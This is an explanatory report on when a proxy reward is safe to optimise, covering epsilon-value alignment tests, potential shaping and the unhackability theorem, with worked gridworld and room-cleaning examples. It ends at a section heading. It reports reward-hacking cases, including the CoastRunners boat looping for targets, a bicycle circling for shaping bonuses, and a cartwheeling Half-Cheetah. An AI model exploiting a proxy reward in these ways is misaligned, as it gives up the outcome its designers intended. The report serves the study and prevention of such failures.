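# When is a proxy reward close enough? Approximate value alignment, unhackability and how they relate

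## Proxy rewards, policies and how a reward ranks behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal called the reward. The designer writes the reward down or trains a model to produce it from human judgements. In most interesting tasks, the reward the agent is given captures only part of what the designer wants, so it is called the proxy reward, R̃. The true reward, R, would capture all of it. This report is about when it is safe to optimise R̃ even though it differs slightly from R.

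When optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward, the result is usually called reward hacking. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players score by hitting targets along the route, and that the game does not directly reward progress round the course. The developers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Score and progress presumably go together well enough when people play the game in the ordinary way, but they stopped doing so once the search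 for a high score led to behaviour that nobody had in mind.

Researchers have since defined "good enough" in several precise ways. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) requires the agent's behaviour to earn almost as much true reward as any behaviour could. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) requires that no change in behaviour raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A later standard requires only that optimising the proxy improve on a policy already known to be acceptable. All of these definitions compare two rewards by the behaviour they favour, so stating them precisely requires terms for behaviour and its value.

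### Environments, policies and value

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 (below 1 in what follows), and a reward. The environment is everything except the reward. Defining it separately makes it possible to hold the environment fixed and study what happens when R̃ replaces R.

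Skalse and colleagues analyse a small environment with two states, left and right. In either state the agent can go left or right, and the action always succeeds, so going left from the left state means staying there. The agent starts in each state with probability ½, and γ is ½. One of the rewards they consider gives 0 for staying on the left, 3 for moving from left to right, 2 for moving from right to left, and 1 for staying on the right.

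A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. This environment has four deterministic policies: always go left, always go right, stay put, and switch sides at every step.

The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, where the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. An agent that starts on the left and switches at every step collects rewards of 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on forever. With γ = ½, its return is 3 + ½·2 + ¼·3 + ⅛·2 + … = 16/3.

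The state value V(s) of a policy is its expected return when the agent starts in state s. There is no need to sum the series each time, because the values of neighbouring states determine one another. For the switching policy,

V(left) = 3 + ½·V(right) and V(right) = 2 + ½·V(left),

and the solution is V(left) = 16/3, V(right) = 14/3. The policy value J(π) is the expected return from the starting distribution, here the plain average of the two, so J(switch) = 5. The same quantity computed with the proxy reward is J̃(π). Because J averages over starting states, it can look healthy while the policy does badly in a state where the agent seldom starts. V looks at each state separately.

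A policy's regret is how much less true value it earns than the best policy. Switching is the best policy here. If the agent stays on the left for one step and then resumes switching, it gets 0 + ½·16/3 = 8/3 instead of 16/3. If it stays on the right for one step and then resumes switching, it gets 1 + ½·14/3 = 10/3 instead of 14/3. When no single deviation increases the value in any state, no other policy does better. Always going right has J = 3, so its regret is 2. It falls short of the best policy by 4/3 when starting on the left and by 8/3 when starting on the right.

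### Visit counts and linearity

J can also be computed from visit counts, and much of the theory depends on this method. The visit count of a state and action under a policy is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t.

Take the policy that always goes right. It moves from left to right at most once, at the very first step, and only if it starts on the left, so the count for that move is ½. Staying on the right has a count of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 if the agent starts there, and of 1 if it starts on the left and arrives a step late; the average is 1.5. Multiply each count by its reward and add: 3·0.5 + 1·1.5 = 3, as before. In general

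J(π) = Σ R(s,a) × (visit count of s,a under π),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action. If the reward also depends on the state that follows, one first averages it over the possible next states. For the four deterministic policies the counts are these.

| Policy | stay left (reward 0) | left to right (reward 3) | right to left (reward 2) | stay right (reward 1) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
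| always left | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| always right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Every row of counts sums to 2 because the discounted number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), whatever the agent does.

The formula makes J linear in the visit counts. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before it starts, then always goes left on heads and always goes right on tails. Its counts are the averages of the two rows (0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75), and its value is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. An ordinary policy that stays put with probability ¾ in each state, without an initial coin toss, has the same counts, so its value is also 2.

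Averaging the action probabilities instead does not preserve this relation. A policy that picks left or right with equal probability at every step has a count of 0.5 in each column and a value of 3, not 2. Rewards are therefore simpler to describe in terms of visit counts. If a policy's counts are treated as a point and the reward as a direction, the policy's value depends only on how far the point lies along that direction.

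### The ranking that a reward induces

J gives each policy one number, so any reward ranks the policies. In the example, switching ranks highest, and always going right ranks above always going left and staying put, which tie. When someone swaps one reward for another, this ranking matters more than the numbers behind it, because an optimiser that moves towards higher value follows the ranking.

A reward is trivial on a set of policies Π if it gives every policy in the set the same value. For instance, a constant reward of 1 at every step gives every policy in the example a value of 2. A reward of zero everywhere is also trivial. Brown and colleagues note that every policy is optimal under this reward, so an agent that maximises it may do anything. Two rewards are equivalent on Π if they rank every pair of policies in Π identically, including ties.

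Both definitions depend on Π, so whether a proxy agrees with the true reward depends partly on which policies one compares. The example reward is trivial on the pair "always left" and "stay put", but not on all four policies. A second reward gives 1 for each move from right to left and 0 otherwise. On the pair "always right" and "switch", it is equivalent to the original reward, because both rank "switch" first. The two rewards are no longer equivalent if the set also includes "always left", because the new reward gives that policy ½ and "always right" 0, whereas the original puts "always right" ahead by 3 to 1.

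### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every J by that number and keeps the policies in the same order. It also multiplies regret, so doubling the reward raises the regret of always going right from 2 to 4, even though the policy's behaviour is unchanged.

A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied as a way to give a learning agent hints without altering what it should learn. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then replace the reward for going from s to s′ by action a with

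R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel in sequence along any run. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second, after discounting, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. If γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, only −Φ(s₀) remains. So the return of every run drops by the potential of its starting state, and J drops by the expected potential at the start. The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so J drops by the same amount for every policy, which leaves the ranking and regret unchanged.

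We can check this on the example by setting Φ(left) = 0 and Φ(right) = 2. The reward for staying left remains 0. Moving from left to right now gives 3 + ½·2 − 0 = 4, moving from right to left gives 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, and staying right gives 1 + ½·2 − 2 = 0. From the visit counts, the four policies in the order of the table now earn 0, 0, 2 and 4. Each total is 1 less than before, and 1 is the average of the two potentials. The shaped reward is nonzero for only one move, so it looks much cruder than the original, but it would be a perfect proxy. Comparing two rewards entry by entry is therefore a poor way to judge whether one can stand in for the other.

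Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1−γ) in every state. The shaping formula does not use the transition probabilities, so two rewards that differ by shaping remain equivalent when the dynamics change, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies of an environment identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and a third operation, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping its expected reward fixed. The third operation is not needed if the reward is written as a function of state and action alone. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. It also concerns the set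 of all policies. On a smaller set, rewards can be equivalent without being related in this way, as the pair "always right" and "switch" showed.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of what goes wrong with a hint of the wrong form. A bicycle loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at the goal, with no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal but no penalty for moves away from it. A move forward and a move back then net 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can collect reward for ever without reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from potentials that rise by 3 at each stage, each move back also loses 3, and the round trip nets −2, as it did under the original reward. The slides also quote Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal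 without punishing it for driving away, and got an agent that rode in circles around the starting point.

DeepMind (2020) explains the CoastRunners boat in the same terms, treating the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was optimal because it was not potential-based. This fits the boat's loop in the lagoon, since the targets gave reward again on every lap. But it differs slightly from OpenAI's account, in which the agent had no separate reward for racing well that the targets could have supplemented. Its only reward was the score from hitting targets, although the developers wanted it to finish the race.

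### A robot and three rooms

Skalse and colleagues give an example with no dynamics, which is useful for comparing standards. A household robot chooses once which rooms to clean out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and then the task ends, so discounting plays no part. A deterministic policy is a list of three entries, one for each room in that order, with 1 for a room the robot cleans and 0 for a room it leaves. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such policies. A reward is a list of three non-negative numbers in the same order, and the value of a policy is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans. With the reward [1, 2, 3], the policy [1, 0, 1], which cleans the attic and the kitchen, has the value 1 + 3 = 4.

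## Near-optimal behaviour as the standard: ε-value alignment

One way to judge a proxy is to let an agent maximise it and see how much true reward the resulting behaviour gives up. Brown and colleagues start from that loss. Let V*(s) be the highest true value that any policy can achieve from state s, and V^π(s) the true value of policy π from the same state. They call π ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε in every state s,

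and exactly aligned if this holds with ε = 0.

Both values in the definition use the true reward rather than the proxy, so ε-value alignment is a property of a policy. It does not depend on whether the agent learned the policy from a good reward, copied it from a person or found it by luck.

In the two-state environment, always going right falls furthest short of the optimal value in the right state, by 8/3. The smallest ε for which it is ε-value aligned is therefore 8/3, although its regret is only 2. Regret averages the shortfalls over starting states, so an ε-value aligned policy always has regret of at most ε. But a policy with regret of at most ε may not be ε-value aligned. If the agent started on the right only once in a hundred runs, the regret of always going right would drop to about 1.35, but the shortfall in the right state would still be 8/3. The definition also covers states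 that the policy would never enter, which is demanding but makes sense if a gust of wind or another driver might put the agent there.

### From policies to proxies

A designer chooses a reward, and the agent then finds a policy. To connect the reward to the policy, Brown and colleagues consider a rational robot, which takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward. By their Corollary 1, such a robot is exactly aligned with a human if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the human's. The same idea extends to inexact proxies, where R̃ is an ε-aligned proxy if every policy that is optimal under R̃ is ε-value aligned.

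The word "every" matters because a proxy can have several optimal policies. Every policy is optimal for the all-zero reward, so an agent with that reward may switch sides at every step and lose nothing, or it may always go left. If it always goes left, it earns 0 from the left state, where the best policy earns 16/3. The all-zero reward is therefore only a 16/3-aligned proxy, and 16/3 is the largest loss any policy can have in this environment. If the definition required only one of the proxy's optimal policies to be good, the all-zero reward would count as a perfect proxy even though it carries no information.

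We can compute the smallest ε for which R̃ is an ε-aligned proxy without checking each optimal policy separately. We first find which actions are optimal under R̃ in each state, then search the policies that use only those actions for the one with the lowest true value. Some deterministic policy among them attains the lowest value in every state at once, just as some policy attains the highest. The smallest ε is the largest gap in any state between V* and the value of this worst policy.

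### The case for measuring loss

The main advantage of the standard is that ε measures the designer's potential loss in the same units as the true reward, such as minutes or euros. Comparing rankings shows that two rewards disagree, but not how much the designer could lose as a result.

The standard also allows differences that do no harm once the agent has reached an optimum. The proxy that rewards only moves from right to left ranks "always left" and "always right" in the wrong order, but its only optimal policy is to switch at every step, so the proxy is exactly aligned.

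ε does need careful reading, though. Like regret, it grows with the scale of the true reward, so an ε of 1 means nothing unless that scale is known. The discount factor matters too: a loss of 0.1 at every step adds up to 0.2 when γ is ½ and to 10 when γ is 0.99. And V is an expectation. A policy may fall short by 1 because it wastes a little on every run, or because it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 100. The definition treats these two policies alike, so a designer who particularly fears the rare disaster has to build that into R.

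Another advantage of the standard is that it can be tested, at least under some assumptions. Brown and colleagues wanted a short list of questions that a human could put to any agent, much like a driving test.

### Alignment as a set of inequalities

Suppose the reward of a state is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …. A feature might indicate whether a map cell is water, and its weight is the reward for entering a water cell. The value of a policy is linear in the discounted feature totals along its runs, just as it is linear in visit counts.

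Let Φ(s,a) be the list of expected feature totals when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the truly optimal policy afterwards. If a is optimal in s and b is not, then

w · [Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)] > 0.

Now put the proxy's weights, w′, in place of w. The weights that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a plane through the origin, which is why it is called a half-space constraint. Each pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action in the same state supplies one. The weights that satisfy all of them form a flat-sided region, the aligned reward polytope. If the differences in square brackets become the rows of a matrix Δ, the whole test is to check that

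Δw′ > 0,

with every entry strictly positive.

When the true reward has a single optimal action in each state and w′ satisfies every inequality, any departure from the truly optimal policy does worse under the proxy. That policy is therefore the proxy's only optimal policy, and the proxy is exactly aligned. If w′ instead fails an inequality, some wrong action is at least as good as the right one under the proxy, so the truly optimal policy can't be the proxy's only optimal policy.

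The strict sign distinguishes the consistent reward set of a policy from the aligned reward set of R. The consistent reward set contains every reward under which the policy is optimal, so it always includes the all-zero reward. The aligned reward set contains only rewards whose optimal policies are all optimal under R, so it excludes the all-zero reward unless every policy is optimal under R.

The lemma of Brown and colleagues does not rule out problems caused by ties in the true reward R. For example, two exits from a crossroads may be equally good under R, while the second is much better under the proxy. If the tester computes Φ with a policy that takes the first exit, the test misses how attractive the crossroads is to the agent. An agent that passes may then take a bad road to get there.

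### A small island

Brown and colleagues illustrate their tests on an island gridworld with rewards of 50 for the goal, −1 for land and −50 for water. A smaller map with the same rewards and no discounting keeps the sums simple enough to do by hand. From the start, a robot can take a short path over three land cells, a long path over five, or a shortcut over one land cell and one water cell. From the second cell of the short path, it can step onto either the last land cell or a water cell. Every route collects the 50 for reaching the goal, so the goal's weight cancels when comparing routes, leaving two features, land and water.

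The short dry path earns 50 − 3 = 47, the long one 45, and the shortcut 50 − 1 − 50 = −1. Subtracting the feature counts (land, water) of each alternative from those of the short path gives the rows of Δ:

- short against long path: (3, 0) − (5, 0) = (−2, 0), so −2w′_land > 0;
- short path against shortcut: (3, 0) − (1, 1) = (2, −1), so 2w′_land − w′_water > 0;
- land against water at the second choice: (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), so w′_land − w′_water > 0.

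The last row is half the first plus the second, so any weights that satisfy those two also satisfy it, and the tester can drop it. The two remaining checks require that land carry a penalty and that the penalty for water be more than twice the penalty for land. The table shows the results of these checks for several robots.

| Weights (land, water) | −2w′_land | 2w′_land − w′_water | Result | Most true value lost |
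|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −50 (true) | 2 | 48 | pass | 0 |
| −1, −5 | 2 | 3 | pass | 0 |
| −3, −5 | 6 | −1 | fail | 48 |
| 0, −50 | 0 | 50 | fail | 2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | fail | 49 |

The robot with weights −1 and −5 gives water a tenth of the correct penalty and still behaves optimally. The robot with weights 0 and −50 has the correct penalty for water but none for distance, so it may take the long path. It fails the exact alignment test, Δw′ > 0, but its reward is a 2-aligned proxy, which would be good enough for many purposes. The test checks only for exact alignment, and the number of failed inequalities does not indicate the size of the loss.

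A tester who can read the robot's weights w′ can compute Δw′ directly. A tester who can't may ask for the robot's reward in enough cells to solve for the weights, or describe two routes and ask which one the robot prefers. Two of these route comparisons are enough here, because each answer gives the sign of one entry of Δw′.

The robot's actions are weaker evidence. The robot that doesn't mind walking may take the short path while the tester watches, then the long path the next day. Even the all-zero robot could choose correctly in every state by chance. Brown and colleagues therefore show in their Proposition 1 that action queries alone cannot certify exact alignment. The tester can use them to expose a bad agent or show that one particular policy is good, but doesn't learn whether the agent was indifferent.

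### Testing across many environments

A proxy reward that is exactly aligned on one map may not be aligned on another. Suppose the only dry path on a second island takes ten land cells, and the shortcut is the same as before. The robot with weights −1 and −5, whose proxy was exactly aligned on the first island, now gets a penalty of 10 for the dry path and 6 for the shortcut, so it wades. By the true reward, it loses 41.

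In Theorem 2, Brown and colleagues deal with this by letting the tester design the environments. They prove that two such environments are enough to establish ε-value alignment across all environments with the same states and true reward, no matter how their actions and transitions differ. We can see why by working through a pair of environments built from lotteries.

Suppose the true reward R depends only on the current state and is scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. In each state s, the agent can stay forever or enter a lottery that moves it permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. The two options are worth the same under R when p = R(s). In one environment, the tester sets p to min(R(s) + δ, 1), and entering the lottery must be among the agent's optimal choices. In the other, the tester sets p to max(R(s)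 − δ, 0), and staying must be among them.

An agent that passes in every state, and whose reward is not constant, must value the best state above the worst. Otherwise a higher p would make the lottery less attractive to it. Its reward can therefore be rescaled to 0 in the worst state and 1 in the best, and the two conditions then imply that it differs from R by at most δ in any state. In any environment with these states, the values of a policy under the two rewards differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ). An agent that picks the best policy by its own reward can overrate that policy by up to this amount and underrate the best alternative by up to the same amount. Its policy is therefore at most 2δ/(1−γ) worse than optimal under R, and setting δ = ε(1−γ)/2 keeps this loss within ε.

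Two environments are enough for a strong guarantee, but only under strong assumptions. The agent has to reveal its optimal choices in every state of both, so the number of answers grows with the number of states. The tester must know the true reward of each state and be able to build the lotteries. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, where the largest possible loss is 10, δ is only 0.05. Here ε refers to the rescaled true reward. The theorem also has to exclude agents with a constant reward, because they are indifferent everywhere and would pass. Failing the test proves little, because an agent whose reward is off by more than δ may still act well in every environment that anyone cares about.

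### Experiments with driving

A tester who can write down w could give it to the agent directly, so the explicit test is most useful for agents that someone else trained or that learned their reward from data. More often, people can't write down their values but can apply them to cases, so Brown and colleagues also build the test from preferences. A person compares pairs of trajectories, each answer gives a half-space constraint on the weights, and the tester removes constraints that others already imply.

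They tried this in a driving simulator, with a known reward function answering in place of a person. The best tests told aligned from misaligned agents with 100 percent accuracy. Eliciting more than 50 preferences brought little gain, and one test with perfect accuracy kept just six of 100 questions. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a longer series of over 1,000 elicited questions, so the result shows that a very short test can replace a very long one. It is only indirect evidence about how much true value a passing agent would lose on the road. The long series may also be too strict, since an agent can fail by misjudging two bad trajectories that it would never choose between.

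In a pilot with real human labels, accuracy was 72 percent. The researchers supplied the preferences and labels themselves, so the pilot is weak evidence of how the method would perform with other people. The drop from 100 percent is unsurprising, because people answer inconsistently and their values may not be linear in the chosen features, but it is large enough that the synthetic results are not a reliable estimate of how the method would work in practice.

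Short tests matter because human judgement is expensive. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, identifies cost as the shared limitation of the methods it covers that rely on human verdicts. It also notes that these verdicts are the labels closest to the intended task and can be used to train cheaper automatic verifiers.

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) replicated the gridworld results in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*. They rebuilt the method from scratch and found high accuracy, with few aligned agents rejected and few misaligned ones accepted. They also extended the tests to rewards that are non-linear in the features and to a larger set of actions. They did not replicate the driving experiments, where the harder questions about human answers arise.

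### Features that the agent may not share

All the tests built on Δ assume that agent and human describe the world with the same features. Learned rewards often violate this assumption. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of a car trained on data in which drivers always stop for pedestrians walking dogs, and in which no dog appears alone. Rewards for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for either, or for any object fit the data equally well, and a car with the wrong one may not stop for a stray dog. In their view, alignment verification like that of Brown and colleagues can check only situations that occur in training, and can detect a bad reward but not repair it. The first criticism is fair for a test built from one environment. Theorem 2 covers other environments, but only those made up of states the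 tester already knows.

Mahmud and colleagues instead have the tester pick a state from the training data and ask the agent to explain its reward there by scoring how much each feature contributed. For example, when a car approaches a person with a dog, a low score for "dog" reveals the problem before the car meets a dog alone. If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent offers another based on a different reward that fits the data, the tester ranks the two, and the agent updates its reward. This repeats until the reward passes in all the chosen states.

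They tested the method in five simulated domains, where features that always occurred together in training no longer did so in the test. In one domain, water was always in the same places during training but in different places in the test. A standard method that learned from ranked trajectories earned an average reward of −6.33 in the test, against an optimum of 2.00, often because it had attached the penalty to the location instead of the water. With feedback on explanations, the agent reached 2.00. More ranked trajectories did not help; for linear rewards, accuracy stopped improving beyond 128 trajectories. In the dog-walking domain, explanations based on the gradient of the reward raised the average from −4.19 to −2.01, where −2.00 was optimal. But saliency maps, which show the strength of a feature's influence without its sign, lowered it to −15.6.

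These figures are averages over test runs, so they don't establish ε-value alignment, which requires a bound in every state. Mahmud and colleagues also reported worst cases and counted how often agents avoided lava, water or pedestrians, because averages can hide such failures. In the linear case of their theory, an exact gradient explanation is the list of weights, so one correct explanation from the tester is enough to decide alignment, much as reading w′ is in the original test. When the tester can only rank explanations, each random pair halves the set of candidate rewards on average. Both results assume that the tester is right. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a 2024 overview by the same researchers, lists formal guarantees that allow for mistaken critics as future work.

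Other work also aims to verify alignment, but without measuring lost value. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) discusses the driving test as related work but checks its own robot by the Hausdorff distance between the robot's path and a human's, which is the furthest that either path strays from the other. This needs no reward function, but it doesn't show how much a deviation matters. A path ten centimetres from the human's may be harmless on a lawn but disastrous at the edge of a pond.

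*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the worry about action queries to language models. It defines a hypothesis about a model's alignment as verifiable only if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of observable behaviour under the evaluation. The all-zero robot that happens to act well is a simple example of how verifiability can fail. However, ε-value alignment requires less than this definition. The tester on the island did not have to find the robot's exact weights, because a wedge of weights leads to the same good behaviour. Ambiguity is a problem only if some reward that fits the evidence has a bad optimal policy.

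### Policies short of the optimum

The definition of an ε-aligned proxy considers only optimal policies, so even when a reward passes a correct test, the definition doesn't limit how much true value is lost if an agent falls slightly short of maximising that reward. For example, an island robot with weights −3 for land and −6.01 for water passes, since −2·(−3) = 6 and 2·(−3) + 6.01 = 0.01 are both positive, so its reward is an exactly aligned proxy. But wading scores only 0.01 less under this reward than the short dry path. A training run that stops 0.01 short of the optimum could produce a robot that wades, with a true value of −1 instead of 47.

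Skalse and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, since reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies and better optimisation can change behaviour abruptly. They cite an agent in the simulated Half-Cheetah task that discovered cartwheeling and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Training can also pass through worse policies on the way to a good optimum. With the proxy that rewards only moves from right to left, an agent that changes from "always right" to "always left" gains proxy value and loses true value. That loss matters if training ends there or if the agent is already in use while it learns, even though the proxy's optimal policy is perfect.

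## No reversed preferences as the standard: unhackability over all stochastic policies

Skalse and colleagues test how a proxy ranks every pair of policies, not just which policy it ranks highest, because training may end at any policy along the way. They treat optimisation as a search that produces one candidate policy after another and tends towards higher proxy value. They assume nothing about its path, so it may jump to a very different policy or stop early.

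Two policies π and π′ form a reversal if

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

A reversal is a pair of policies, π and π′, where moving from π to π′ makes an agent better by the proxy reward R̃ but worse by the true reward R. In a given environment, R and R̃ are hackable on a policy set Π if Π contains a reversal, and unhackable otherwise.

The proxy that rewards only moves from right to left is hackable because it ranks "always left" above "always right". Requiring unhackability rules this proxy out even though its only optimal policy is perfect.

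The best argument for such a demanding standard is that its guarantee holds wherever training stops. Suppose an engineer knows the true value of the starting policy, and training then raises the proxy value. If the rewards are unhackable, the true value can't have fallen. The engineer doesn't need to know whether the optimiser reached an optimum or which policies it tried.

The definition forbids only strict reversals, so a change that leaves the proxy value the same can still lower the true value. In the extreme case, a constant reward never forms a reversal with any other reward, so it is unhackable whatever the true reward is, even though it gives the agent no guidance. Unhackability therefore limits the harm from improving the proxy but doesn't guarantee that the proxy gives useful guidance.

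Unhackability is also symmetric, meaning that if R̃ is unhackable with respect to R, then R is unhackable with respect to R̃. This is odd for a standard about one reward standing in for another. Skalse and colleagues considered restricting the definition to sequences of policies along which the proxy value rises, but this would change nothing, because the two policies in any reversal already form such a sequence.

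The relation is not transitive. Every reward is unhackable with a constant reward, so two exactly opposite rewards can both be unhackable with the same third reward. A designer who simplifies a reward in several steps therefore has to compare the final version with the original, even after checking each step. The relation also depends on the policy set Π, since adding policies can create reversals but cannot remove any.

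### Leaving rooms out

The household robot that chooses which rooms to clean shows how easily a reversal can arise. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the owner mentions only the attic and bedroom, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. These rewards are unhackable on the eight deterministic policies. A policy with a higher proxy value cleans at least one more of the two mentioned rooms, and skipping the kitchen loses at most one room, so its true value can't be lower.

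If the owner mentions only the attic, the proxy is [1, 0, 0] and the rewards are hackable:

| Policy | J̃ | J |
|---|---|---|
| clean only the attic, [1, 0, 0] | 1 | 1 |
| clean the bedroom and kitchen, [0, 1, 1] | 0 | 2 |

This is the only reversal among the 28 pairs of policies, but one is enough.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that omissions are safe if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes. This works when the included rooms are equally valuable, but it can fail when they are not. Suppose the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [3, 4, 2] and the proxy is [3, 4, 0]. The omitted kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, but the proxy ranks cleaning the bedroom (4) above cleaning both the attic and kitchen (3), while the true values are 4 and 5.

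There is an exact test for reversals when the proxy gives the right value to every room it includes. A policy's true value is then its proxy value plus the value of any omitted rooms it cleans. The value added by omitted rooms can differ between two policies by at most the total value of those rooms, and for some pairs it differs by that much. So a reversal exists exactly when this total is larger than the smallest positive gap between two policies' proxy values. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], the total and the gap are both 1, so there is no reversal. With [3, 4, 0], the total is 2 and the gap is 1, so there is a reversal.

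If the robot may randomise, it can clean the attic with any probability, however small, so its proxy value can be as close to 0 as one likes and there is no longer a smallest gap. The proxy [1, 1, 0] then fails the test too, because cleaning the attic half the time has a higher proxy value than cleaning only the kitchen (½ against 0) but a lower true value (½ against 1).

Coarse scoring fails in a similar way. Skalse and colleagues compare a true reward that falls off smoothly around a peak with a proxy that has only two values. For example, three neighbouring positions might have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 and proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The proxy never reverses the order of two positions. But an agent in the middle can either stay there or move to one of its neighbours with equal probability. Moving earns more true reward on average than staying (0.6 against 0.5) but less proxy reward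 (0.5 against 1).

### The mixing argument

These failures are instances of a general result, which is easiest to prove for agents that can toss a coin before they start and remember the outcome. Their policies are non-stationary, meaning an action may depend on what has happened so far as well as on the current state.

Suppose that R and R̃ are unhackable on the set of all such policies, and that neither is trivial. Then some policy must be best under both rewards. Otherwise, a policy that is best under R would score higher under R, but lower under R̃, than a policy that is best under R̃, which would be a reversal. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both.

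We can rescale both rewards so that this worst policy has value 0 and the best policy has value 1, without changing how either reward ranks policies. An agent that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise then has value λ under both rewards. So for any value from 0 to 1, we can choose λ to get a policy with that value under both rewards.

Take any other policy π, with rescaled values J(π) = α and J̃(π) = β. If α is less than β, choose λ between them. Then

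J(π) = α < λ and J̃(π) = β > λ,

so π and the mixture form a reversal. If α is greater than β, the same choice gives a reversal in the other direction. Since the rewards are unhackable, α must equal β for every policy. The two rewards give identical values after rescaling, so they are equivalent.

With true rewards [1, 1, 1] and proxy rewards [1, 1, 0], the best policy is to clean everything and the worst is to clean nothing. Cleaning only the kitchen has a rescaled true value of ⅓ and a rescaled proxy value of 0. With λ = ¼, a robot cleans the whole house with probability ¼ and otherwise does nothing. Before rescaling, this policy has a lower true value than cleaning only the kitchen (¾ against 1) but a higher proxy value (½ against 0).

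### The proof for ordinary policies

Ordinary policies are stationary, meaning that their action probabilities depend only on the current state. A mixture made by an initial coin toss is usually not stationary, so Skalse and colleagues use a different argument for stationary policies. But if Π contains every stationary policy, we can repair the mixing argument with visit counts. In each state, we divide the mixture's count for each action by its total count for that state, and use the results as action probabilities. The resulting stationary policy has the same visit counts as the mixture, and therefore the same value under every reward. In the two-state environment, this is how the policy that stays put with probability ¾ matched a coin toss between "always left" and "always right".

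This repair may fail on a smaller policy set, because the stationary replacement may lie outside it. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues still covers many smaller sets, because it requires only that Π contain an open set of policies.

In the two-state environment, a policy is defined by the probability p of going right from the left state and the probability q of going right from the right state. The policies form a square, with the four deterministic policies at its corners. A set of policies is open if, for every policy in it, any small enough change to p and q stays within the set. For example, a disc inside the square, without its edge, is open, but the set of four corners is not.

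The proof first shows that an open set of policies produces an open set of visit counts. Each policy in the two-state environment has four counts, but they obey two equations, because every visit to a state comes either from starting there or from a move into it. This leaves two free numbers, and a policy also has two, p and q. When a policy takes every action with positive probability, we can recover it from its counts by the division just described, so different such policies have different counts. By a topological theorem called invariance of domain, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of the same dimension takes open sets to open sets. So if we slightly change the counts of a policy in our open set, in any direction the equations allow, some other policy in the set has exactly those new counts.

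The second step uses linearity. Pick a policy in the open set and let f be its point in the space of counts. The points with the same true value as f form a flat surface through f, which we call a level plane (in the two-state environment, it is a line). The points with the same proxy value as f form another. If the two planes differ, they cross at f and divide the space around it into four wedges. In one wedge, the true value is higher than at f and the proxy value is lower. This wedge reaches all the way to f, so it contains the counts of some policy in the open set, and that policy forms a reversal with the one we picked.

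If the rewards are unhackable, the planes must therefore coincide. The two values must also increase toward the same side of the shared plane, since otherwise any step off the plane would give a reversal.

The third step extends the agreement between the rewards from policies near f to all of Π. For any two policies in Π, we draw an arrow from the counts of one to the counts of the other. We then shrink the arrow and move it so that it starts at f and fits inside the open set. By linearity, this scales the difference in value between its ends by the same positive factor under either reward, so the sign doesn't change. The rewards agree on the sign for the short arrow, so they also agree on it for the original arrow. They are therefore equivalent on all of Π.

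Skalse and colleagues state in Corollary 1 that any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set of all stationary policies are equivalent. The result places no special conditions on the transition probabilities, but it assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable.

### Equivalent rewards, not only constant ones

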